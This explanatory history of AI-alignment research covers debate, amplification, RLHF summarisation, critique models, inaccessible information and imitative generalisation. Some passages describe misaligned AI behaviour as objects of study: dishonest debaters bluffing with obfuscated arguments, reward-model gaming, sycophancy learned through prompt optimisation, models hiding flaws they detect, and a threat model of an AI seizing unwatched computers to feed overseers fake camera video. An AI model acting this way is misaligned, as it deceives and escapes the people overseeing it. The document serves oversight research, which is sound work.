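Amplification has the same problem. In a comment on the December 2020 post, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that contains questions the model can't answer. Suppose H wants to know whether a large number is prime, and asks X whether it has a factor in each of a thousand ranges. X can't factor the number, but "no" is almost always the right answer, so X answers "no" every time and H wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Training then teaches X to repeat the mistake. This can happen even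 if everyone involved is honest. Without expanding the whole tree, H can't always distinguish this decomposition from a good one that reached the right answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response was to accept the limit and make debate as efficient as possible within it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, required the honest debater to be able to win with only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, one debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater can find the error by following the calculation from the beginning. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is.

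Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allowed for disagreement among people. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. The model must predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the other model objects, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This version works well only if small changes in people's judgments cannot add up to a large change in the final answer.

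The drawback is that somebody has to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the paper, explains why this may be far too much work. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that replace a huge amount of explicit reasoning. Suppose it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person could check each one only if it were expanded into 1,000 smaller steps. The full argument would have a million steps. If the second debater picks one of the model's steps and the first expands only that one, they need about 2,000 steps.

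But as soon as debaters leave steps unexpanded, they can again obfuscate by filling an argument with claims that neither can check. The follow-up considers letting the second debater test whether the first is bluffing. In the prime-factor case, the second debater could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of the first debater whether the result has a factor in a certain range. A copy that confidently says "no" when the answer is "yes" has been bluffing. This works only if the second debater can produce test questions that look like the real ones and have known answers. The follow-up shows that for some problems based on cryptographic codes, producing such questions is as hard as solving the problem.

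### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find her mistake and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
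2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The scoring compares Bob's earlier probability with the one that his new probabilities imply. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she bet on the right direction and loses if she bet on the wrong one.
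5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the scoring compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% chance and Alice bets that this is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 60%, she gains 0.3 times the stake. If they imply 95%, she loses 0.05 times the stake. Bob's score is the opposite of hers, and the stakes rise each round. Alice also gets a small initial reward that increases with the probability Bob gives her answer.

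An obfuscated argument now helps Alice little. Suppose she supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, so he can reject the main claim without locating the flaw. Alice might pick a subclaim at random and bet that 90% is too low. If a person then judges it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

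Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her gains from such bets close to zero with computation comparable to hers. His computation could still be a large multiple of hers, since the bound on it grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The proof therefore treats the number of subclaims per round as small and fixed. It also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which developers would not have.

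The rising stakes protect Alice if she is honest and Bob isn't. After denying a true claim, Bob can either keep giving false probabilities until a person contradicts him, or start telling the truth and contradict his earlier estimate. In both cases, Alice then gains more than she lost earlier, provided her argument is stable.

### Rejecting false claims and establishing true ones

To see why stability matters, suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob can give each a 99% chance and say that exactly one is false. He has then denied the main claim while being off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, so Alice has almost nothing to bet on. An honest Bob would answer an obfuscated argument the same way, so the scoring can't distinguish the two cases.

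Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that small errors in the subclaims have limited effects. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Removing the majority would take overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, while the conclusion has a 100% chance of changing, which is four times as high, so ρ is 4.

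The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Four rounds with ρ = 4 would take something like 256 debates. Alice can repeatedly halve a mathematical proof with a million steps, which gives ρ = 2 over 20 rounds, but 2²⁰ is about a million, so this saves nothing over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs for a computer to check and use the new protocol for the rest.

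Rejecting false claims, which theorists call soundness, does not require stability. An honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from gaining an advantage even if her argument is unstable and full of questions that neither can answer. Establishing true claims, or completeness, requires Alice to have a stable argument and to know the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise she loses even when she is right. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Safety without stability is an advantage if the alternative is to train on convincing falsehoods, but a judge who rejected every claim would be equally safe.

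The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. In comments on the shorter account, Barnes called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and said the new protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty had always been to accept sound but fragile arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and a judge could already stay safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment.

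Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because dishonest debaters can't construct such arguments for every claim or because honest ones can usually find a compact, stable alternative. Barnes now thought it plausible that the general recipe from 2020 didn't always work, and that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have used independent lines of evidence more. The second hope was a protocol that could identify when debaters could find a flaw if there was one. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma about prime numbers is true, but nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor.

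Irving pointed out that the paper implicitly requires Alice and Bob to know roughly the same things. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to steer through arguments that Bob can't assess. Irving also thought that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted studies to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

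### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger models from OpenAI and Google judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou mostly used a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator had time to adapt.

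Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate it gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, its rewards stayed negative or close to zero, and its behaviour barely changed.

Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. They attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and say the failures are structural, not just a matter of scale. Their results don't establish that, because a prover that hardly changes has not learned to exploit anything, and models this small may be unable to break down a long passage sensibly under any rules. They also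 trained the estimator on correct answers from the larger models, whereas the protocol would reward it for limiting the prover's winnings.

Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations, and they do not regard the study as a refutation of the protocol. They did not measure obfuscation or build a test with deliberately hidden flaws, and their models failed to learn even without an adversary. The 2018 amplification experiments had shown that their training loop could run on simple puzzles, but no experiment had yet shown this for prover-estimator debate.

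## Language-model training at OpenAI, 2019 to 2022

Alongside these tests, Christiano worked on training language models with human feedback. Filan notes that Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano and colleagues had tried the feedback method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, where a rater could judge a clip in seconds, before the team moved on to text.

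### From smart copiers to good summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2. Raters picked the best of four pieces of text, and GPT-2 trained against a reward model fitted to their choices. A model trained this way can drift into gibberish that happens to score well, so the team subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

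Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives a text, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news articles, β was 0.1, so a summary that had become 100 times as likely lost about 0.46 points.

Training GPT-2 on only 5,000 comparisons by human raters made it continue stories more cheerfully or more vividly. Raters preferred the new continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post or article to the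 models' summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater can check very quickly whether a sentence is copied. The researchers concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the model was meant to learn. The training signal had gone wrong even though any rater could have checked the model's output properly by reading one article.

A coding error reversed both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that raters scored lowest. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

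In their conclusion, Ziegler and colleagues considered training language models on human preferences about text a step towards amplification and debate, because both methods require people and models to communicate, and people express complex ideas in words. They did not think language models were ready for either method in full.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and took more care over the raters. They trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches so that they could check the quality. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Raters preferred the summaries of Reddit posts written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model about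 ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The posters' summaries were not hard to improve on, because many Reddit users summarise their own posts badly.

The team also found that as they optimized a model more strongly against a reward model, people's ratings of its summaries rose at first and then fell. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highest. For tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation, and cited the 2018 amplification paper.

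### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried this on novels, in a project that Christiano managed with Jan Leike. A rater took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so collecting feedback on whole books would have been extremely slow. The team broke the job up instead:

1. A program cuts the book into sections of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words).
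2. The model summarises each section. It also sees summaries of earlier sections, so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins neighbouring summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The third step repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

| Level | What the model summarises | Summaries in a typical book | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | The book's own text | About 200 | 128 tokens |
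| First combination | 10 to 13 section summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Second combination | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | A few | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | The remaining summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

The same model, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, wrote the summaries at every level. Raters did not need to read the book, because for each task they saw what the model saw, either a page or two of the novel or a series of lower-level summaries. They wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two. Three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes. Training then used a reward model, as in 2020.

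Raters could make about three comparisons between summaries of a single section in the time it took to write one summary. Once the model had learned from 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, further comparisons improved it more than further written summaries would have. These results support Ought's decision in 2019 to have people judge answers instead of producing them.

The drawback was that raters checked a summary only against the summaries below it. If one of those blamed the wrong character for a murder, a rater would reward a higher-level summary for repeating the mistake. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the original text, but their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and doing so would have made the raters' job harder.

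### What the ratings and mistakes showed

Two raters read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for the models to have seen them. Each rater wrote a summary, then scored the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average people did much better.

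Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one step to the next. Raters most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. It also missed the point of many books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Other summaries read like lists of events.

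Some mistakes came from splitting up the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter, by which time the summaries have dropped it. Resentment between two characters can build up through dozens of small remarks, none of them important enough to include in a chapter summary. Ought had encountered the same problem with a film review whose praise was spread over several scenes.

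It is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from decomposition and how much from a weak model. The obvious test would be to have people write every summary in the tree, but Wu and colleagues considered that too expensive.

A small side experiment suggests that a better decomposition would have helped. The team took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked whether the final summaries answered them. Ordinary summaries clearly answered 10. When the team included the question at every step, so that the model could look for relevant details, the summaries answered 29. The researchers graded the answers themselves, and some questions were paired with the wrong text. Still, the improvement favours amplification's original design, in which H chooses subquestions to suit the question, over summarising every passage in the same way.

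Training on the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first combination, did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level. The final 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several possible causes. Raters agreed less when working from incoherent summaries, so the training signal was noisier at higher levels. The model may also have practised too little on single sections. But neither explained why more training made the model worse, and the team could not rule out a bug.

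### How close this came to amplification

Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. It applied amplification's central idea to a real task by using a model that could do small pieces of work to help people supply the training signal for larger pieces. Better training on sections generally led to higher-rated summaries one level up.

But a program split the task into parts. A program could do this because every part of a summarising task is another summarising task, which is not true of choosing a transit system. The experiment therefore did not test whether people or models can find good subquestions.

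The team also left out distillation. The book model never learned to summarize a whole book directly, so each new book needed the full tree. Distillation would have required a model that could read far more text at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the work was on the 200 or so sections. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model can absorb the abilities of the combined system and become a stronger assistant in the next round.

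### Judging results afterwards

Wu and colleagues noted that their method also resembled recursive reward modelling, which Leike and others had proposed at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In that approach, the first agent, A₁, learns from ordinary human feedback. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, which learns from the resulting feedback and helps evaluate A₃, and so on.

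Suppose A₂ writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the helpers by judging their work directly. The user then uses the helpers' reports to score the novel.

The agenda classed recursive reward modelling as a kind of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation or supervised learning. In basic amplification, X's answer can be only as good as the reasoning that H and the copies of X put into it, whereas in recursive reward modelling the agent acts first and the user judges the outcome. For example, if a city could test transit designs in a realistic simulation, an agent could propose a route for reasons no planner could follow, and the planner's assistants could measure the simulated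 journey times.

This would allow an agent to use knowledge that it cannot explain, such as the translator's feel for language in Wei Dai's objection to amplification. It is also riskier, because an action can look harmless until it has done damage, and because a group of weaker assistants has to keep a stronger agent in check. The agenda left open whether one agent's mistakes would grow in the next. It also warned that the evaluation must cover everything that matters, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. The suggested remedy was to have one agent list what to check and another point out what was missing.

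### Training models to find flaws

Pointing out flaws is one of the simplest ways for a model to help an evaluator. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used human examples to train a model to summarise what a passage said about a given topic and to criticise such summaries. Raters then looked for as many flaws in summaries as they could, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, sometimes deliberately planting a flaw that would be hard to spot.

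| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, raters with assistance found about 50% more flaws. They are unlikely to have simply accepted whatever the model suggested, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged almost the same share of criticisms valid in both conditions (last row).

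Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, and many of the extra flaws they found were minor omissions. The task was also fairly easy, since a person could do it in about ten minutes, so the experiment shows that critiques help people who could have checked the work themselves. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that some evaluations don't get easier when broken into parts. For example, judging a plan to stop climate change raises hard economic questions, and answering those may require predicting climate change.

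Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. This was encouraging, because an assistant that improved more slowly than the model it was checking would soon be useless.

The team also asked whether models stated all the flaws they could detect. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the same passage. One way to choose between them is to ask the model how likely each is to contain a flaw. Another is to have it criticise both and let a person reject the one with the more serious valid criticism. If the first method chooses better summaries, the model is detecting problems that its critiques leave out.

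On summaries, the first method chose better, and the gap did not shrink as models got larger. The gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap on summaries may exist because a model could recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that the summary is flawed without having found anything wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues still thought that getting models to reveal problems they cannot put into words might be a core difficulty of alignment, and cited ARC's first report, from 2021.

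OpenAI later trained critics with reinforcement learning as well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train models to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated "flawless", though most of these examples did not involve code.

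These critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to reject good work. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. This is a practical reason to keep people in the process, at least while they can still tell real bugs from invented ones.

### Whether amplification survived

On one reading, parts of amplification survived. Wu and colleagues explicitly built on it, and the critics of 2022 and 2024 were AI assistants that made human overseers more effective. Researchers had dropped the tree of subquestions but kept the idea that people should not have to supply the training signal alone.

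On a more sceptical reading, ordinary human feedback helped to produce ChatGPT, while the more ambitious methods stayed in research papers. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* wrote that most follow-up work to human feedback "didn't work that well for GPT-3". The book project fits that description, since its summaries were mostly poor and training on the full tree did not improve them.

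The sceptical reading is right about repetition, the part of amplification that was meant to take it beyond human scale. An assistant that helps people find more bugs is useful even if nobody repeats the process, but amplification depends on repeating it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues still listed training on assisted evaluations, and then training critics of critics, as future work.

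## Knowledge that amplification and debate could not reach

While these experiments were under way, Christiano was working out a theoretical objection to his own proposals, which was that a model may be unable to turn some of its knowledge into an argument at all. This differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty is finding the flaw in an argument. In comments on *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he recalled discussing the example of translation at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought that learning might happen inside amplification's tree of questions. Until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like amplification would work without many big changes. By early 2018, before OpenAI had published its first tests of either method, he thought amplification needed fundamental extra ingredients.

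### An overseer who knows what the model knows

In 2019 Christiano tried to define what amplification and debate would have to achieve, a property he called universality. A system for answering questions, such as a person with AI assistants, is universal if it is better informed than any computation slightly less powerful than itself.

Many computations don't answer questions, so Christiano attributed to a computation any belief that an observer could reasonably infer from what it does. For example, if a chess program gives up a rook, an observer who assumes it is trying to win can infer that it believes the sacrifice pays off.

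Being better informed doesn't mean being right every time, because a worse-informed guess can be lucky. Christiano therefore took the viewpoint of an observer who sees both sets of beliefs. Let X be an unknown quantity, a the system's estimate of it and c the computation's estimate. In simplified form, the system is better informed if the observer's own expectation always satisfies

E[X | a, c] = a

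Suppose the overseer of a transit model expects a line to carry 40,000 passengers a day, and the model's behaviour implies 60,000. If the overseer is universal, someone who knows both figures should still expect 40,000, because the overseer has already taken into account any useful information behind the model's figure. Universality would also protect against sabotage, because the overseer would know about any working back door that a model hid in a computer it designed.

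Christiano was hopeful about computations that reason in explicit steps, since an overseer can follow them. He was more worried about computations that work but are opaque. A typical one searches through a huge number of programs, keeps the one that best predicts past data, and runs it on new cases. Training a neural network is roughly this kind of search.

### Why subquestions do not recover it

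*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead. They can check every forecast against the sky, but they can't learn from those checks what the model has learned about why planets move as they do.

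In 2020 Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check will also report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible, but her thoughts are inaccessible even if a model represents them to predict her words.

Developers could train the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts, but they could reward only answers that seem plausible and consistent. The model could earn that reward by predicting which answer the trainer will like best. Christiano thought the model might learn this more easily than it would learn to describe its own representation of Alice's mind.

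His argument that amplification and debate would not solve this has four steps:

1. Training tries out a vast number of possible models on more data than anyone could read, and keeps one that predicts well.
2. That record of success may be the only reason to believe what the model implies about a new case.
3. To check the record through subquestions, assistants or debaters need intermediate results, such as how well a rule worked on each half of the data.
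4. The model cannot memorise all these results, because there are too many. It cannot work them out again when somebody asks a question either, because that would mean repeating much of its training.

Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater claims that reasoning about energy solves a certain kind of problem more reliably than adding up forces, because it has worked better in the past, and the other claims the opposite. They could split the past problems in half and argue about each half, as Alice and Bob did with the prime numbers. But with a million past problems, the honest debater would have to know how often each method worked on all of them, on each half, on each quarter and so on down to single problems, which is about two million counts for one rule of thumb. A model that learned from the problems may have a good sense of which method to use without having kept any of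 these counts.

Christiano wrote in 2021 that it was not "super obvious" that learning inside the tree couldn't work, and that nobody had written up a very clean argument against it. The objection applies most clearly to knowledge that consists of a great many weak regularities, such as much of a person's knowledge of a language.

### Translating a language known only through text

*“Unsupervised” translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020) describes a case in which people have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no bilingual speakers or translations. They train a language model on the text, and it becomes fluent in both languages. The model seems to have what it needs to explain a Klingon sentence in English, but they have no obvious way to train it to do so. This is harder than the case Wei Dai raised in 2018, in which the overseer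 could be an expert translator.

Human feedback fails because a rater who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better. Debate doesn't easily help either. Suppose one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They can quote passages containing the word, but each is weak evidence. If 1,000 independent passages each favour "great" by odds of only 1.01 to 1, together they favour it by about 21,000 to 1 (1.01^1000). A model can learn from the combined evidence during training, but a judge who sees one passage at a time has almost no basis for choosing between the answers.

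The debaters would also have to agree on what the rest of each passage means, which may be as hard as answering the original question. And the model may not be able to find the passages. Someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list all the sentences that taught them a word, and Christiano saw no reason to expect that a language model could.

Researchers already had methods for learning to translate without matched texts. Christiano thought them impressive, but they were specific to translation, and he knew of none that would make a model describe its uncertainty. He wanted a model that could explain, for example, that a word refers to a small animal, probably something like a frog.

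A commenter suggested that each debater write a whole English–Klingon dictionary, and that the judge pick whichever helps more with a random passage. Christiano replied that repeating such a debate many times would probably take too many resources. A dictionary also leaves out most of what a translator knows, so someone with only a Spanish dictionary translates badly.

### The cost of distrust and the danger of trust

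People could decide not to use knowledge they can't check. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on quantities that are easy to measure. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and the quality of its own code, and would soon lose to its competitors. Similarly, a firm that ignores a model's strong intuitions about which business plans will make money may fall behind one that follows those intuitions.

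A firm that can judge a model only by its results faces the original danger again. *My research methodology* describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show if it carries out a plan, and picks the plan whose predicted video people like best. Its predictions depend partly on events off camera, such as which code a computer is running. One plan might take over computers that nobody is watching and use them to feed the cameras convincing fake video. The AI's model of the world would include the takeover, but people would see only the fake video, which could look better than any real outcome. Amplification would not help them if it gave them no way to find out what was happening off camera.

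Christiano also pointed out that the risks are lopsided. To use AI for human flourishing, people specifically need to find out whether a plan is good for them. But almost any long-term goal that training can specify gives an AI a reason to accumulate influence, which is enough to make it dangerous.

### Searching for a description people can use

A month after setting out the problem of inaccessible information, Christiano proposed a way round it called learning the prior, later known as imitative generalisation. This method searches for a description of the world, z, that people can understand and use to predict the data themselves, whereas ordinary training searches for a network that predicts the data, whether or not anyone can understand it.

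Let D be a set of past cases, each with an input x and a known answer y. The procedure is:

1. People judge how plausible z is before seeing the data. This is its prior probability, Prior(z).
2. Taking z as true, people estimate the probability of the known answer in each past case, P(y | x, z).
3. The search looks for the z with the highest total score:

   z* = the z that maximises log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), with the sum taken over all the cases in D

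4. People use z* to answer a sample of new cases, and a model learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

Nobody could make all the judgments in steps 1 and 2 by hand, so models learn to imitate those judgments too. The score follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior beliefs with evidence.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the idea with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but not the names of the breeds. Every husky in the past photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new ones are on grass. A network might learn to identify huskies by a lot of white in the bottom half of the picture, which works on the past photographs but fails on the new ones.

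Suppose we have 100 past photographs of ten breeds, and z is a short guide to telling the breeds apart. With either of two guides, people give the right breed a 95% probability for every photograph. Without a guide, they can only give each breed 10%. The priors are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Guide | Prior | Log prior | Log probability of the 100 labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
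| Huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Huskies are pictures with snow | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |
| No guidance | 1 in 2 | −0.7 | −230.3 | −231.0 |

The data rule out having no guide but don't favor either of the other two options. The prior favors the guide that ignores the ground, because people find it odd that a breed's name should depend on where the dog is standing. With that guide, they correctly label a husky on grass. The new photographs differ from the old ones, but people do the generalizing, and the model only imitates their answers on photographs of the new kind.

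For Klingon, z would be a helper model that explains phrases. People would use its explanations to predict the next word of Klingon texts, and the helper would be trained until their predictions were good. They could then use the same helper to judge translations into English, and a translator could learn from their judgments. As Barnes told Filan, this takes one pass over the data, so debaters don't have to go through the data again in every argument. They could settle a debate about "qapla", for example, by consulting the helper.

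### Can people read everything a network learns?

The approach depends heavily on the prior. A helper could announce that the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", which would give a perfect prediction without explaining anything. More generally, z could be an instruction to copy whatever a large neural network outputs. People would then be trusting the network again, so they would need to give such a z a low prior. Christiano called his plan for Klingon a "vague hope", though he later thought a crude prior might be enough there, since people mostly need to insist that the helper explain what words mean.

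Finding z may also be much harder than training a network. Written out, everything a network has learned could fill a library, so Christiano suggested that two models debate what that text implies about each case, quoting only short passages to the judge. But Barnes doubted that text could efficiently hold everything learned by AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

Barnes also described a z made of a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could notice something suspicious, like a husky detector that responds only to a snow detector, even if some parts of the network were left unexplained. This approach would face the same difficulty as interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside networks. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

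Later research gives some idea of how much performance is lost by relying on readable instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to earn more reward, without changing that model's weights. One reward favoured agreeing with users' mistaken ideas when the users were trusting, but not when they were sceptical. The resulting instructions explicitly told the model to sort users into believers and sceptics, so a reader could find that part and delete it. But in two of the three settings, no instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. The shortfall may reflect a weak search as well as the limits of what written instructions can convey, and Biddulph and Carroll saw plenty of room for improvement. A commenter saw big similarities to imitative generalisation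 and knew of no experiments on it. The study tested only part of that idea, because nobody scored the instructions for plausibility during the search.

### A model made of atoms

Christiano thought that imitative generalisation could fail even if people understood z and the search worked perfectly. In *My research methodology*, he imagined an AI that learns to predict videos by simulating the world, including people, atom by atom. It also finds an easy way to read the video data directly off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores the videos, so it never needs a concept of a person or a camera.

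Any z that lets people predict these videos must contain the facts about atoms. People also want z to include a description of which atoms make up a person and whether that person is safe. Suppose they give this extra description a prior of 1 in 1,000. Adding it lowers z's score by 6.9 and doesn't improve the predictions, because the facts about atoms are already enough to predict every frame. The search therefore leaves the description out.

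Christiano had considered a similar case in 2019, with a simulated room containing two people, Alice and Bob. He hoped an overseer could discover how the room's atoms related to Alice and Bob, because the connection would help explain other facts. In the later story, the connection explains no further data.

He then found that the story contradicted itself. The computer running the simulation is part of the world the AI has to predict, and no computer can simulate every detail of a world that includes itself. A real AI would have to take shortcuts and treat some things in more general terms.

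But those terms could still be finer-grained than the ones people use, or simple but alien to them. A description in such terms might predict the videos without mentioning whether anyone is safe or whether a camera feed is accurate, and adding those facts would still lower its score. Christiano kept this revised version because he thought it could probably happen. He went back to trying to improve or replace imitative generalisation, and ARC's first report addressed the same problem.

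## The return to theory in 2021 and the dispute over method

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. After a few months of planning, theoretical work and time off, he introduced his new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on 26 April in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021). He was its only member and was working on theory, but he expected ARC to also implement and study the resulting techniques, perhaps quite soon. By early 2022 ARC had a second researcher, Mark Xu. In *ARC is hiring!*, the center said it aimed to find methods that keep working no matter how far developers scale up their models or how those models work inside.

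### Departures from OpenAI

Irving had left OpenAI first, though he was still there on 24 April 2019, when he gave the talk *Safety at OpenAI* (2019). In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls leading OpenAI's Reflection Team and later DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. By 2022 he had worked on three projects that Filan presented as steps towards debate in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). The projects aimed to get language models to find flaws in language models, to support claims with citations, and to judge how uncertain they should be about the quality of an answer.

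Dario Amodei, a co-author of both 2018 papers, left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, according to the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Amanda Askell, who had written with Irving about testing debate on people, left at about the same time. After Christiano also left, none of the debate paper's three authors worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had proposed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team.

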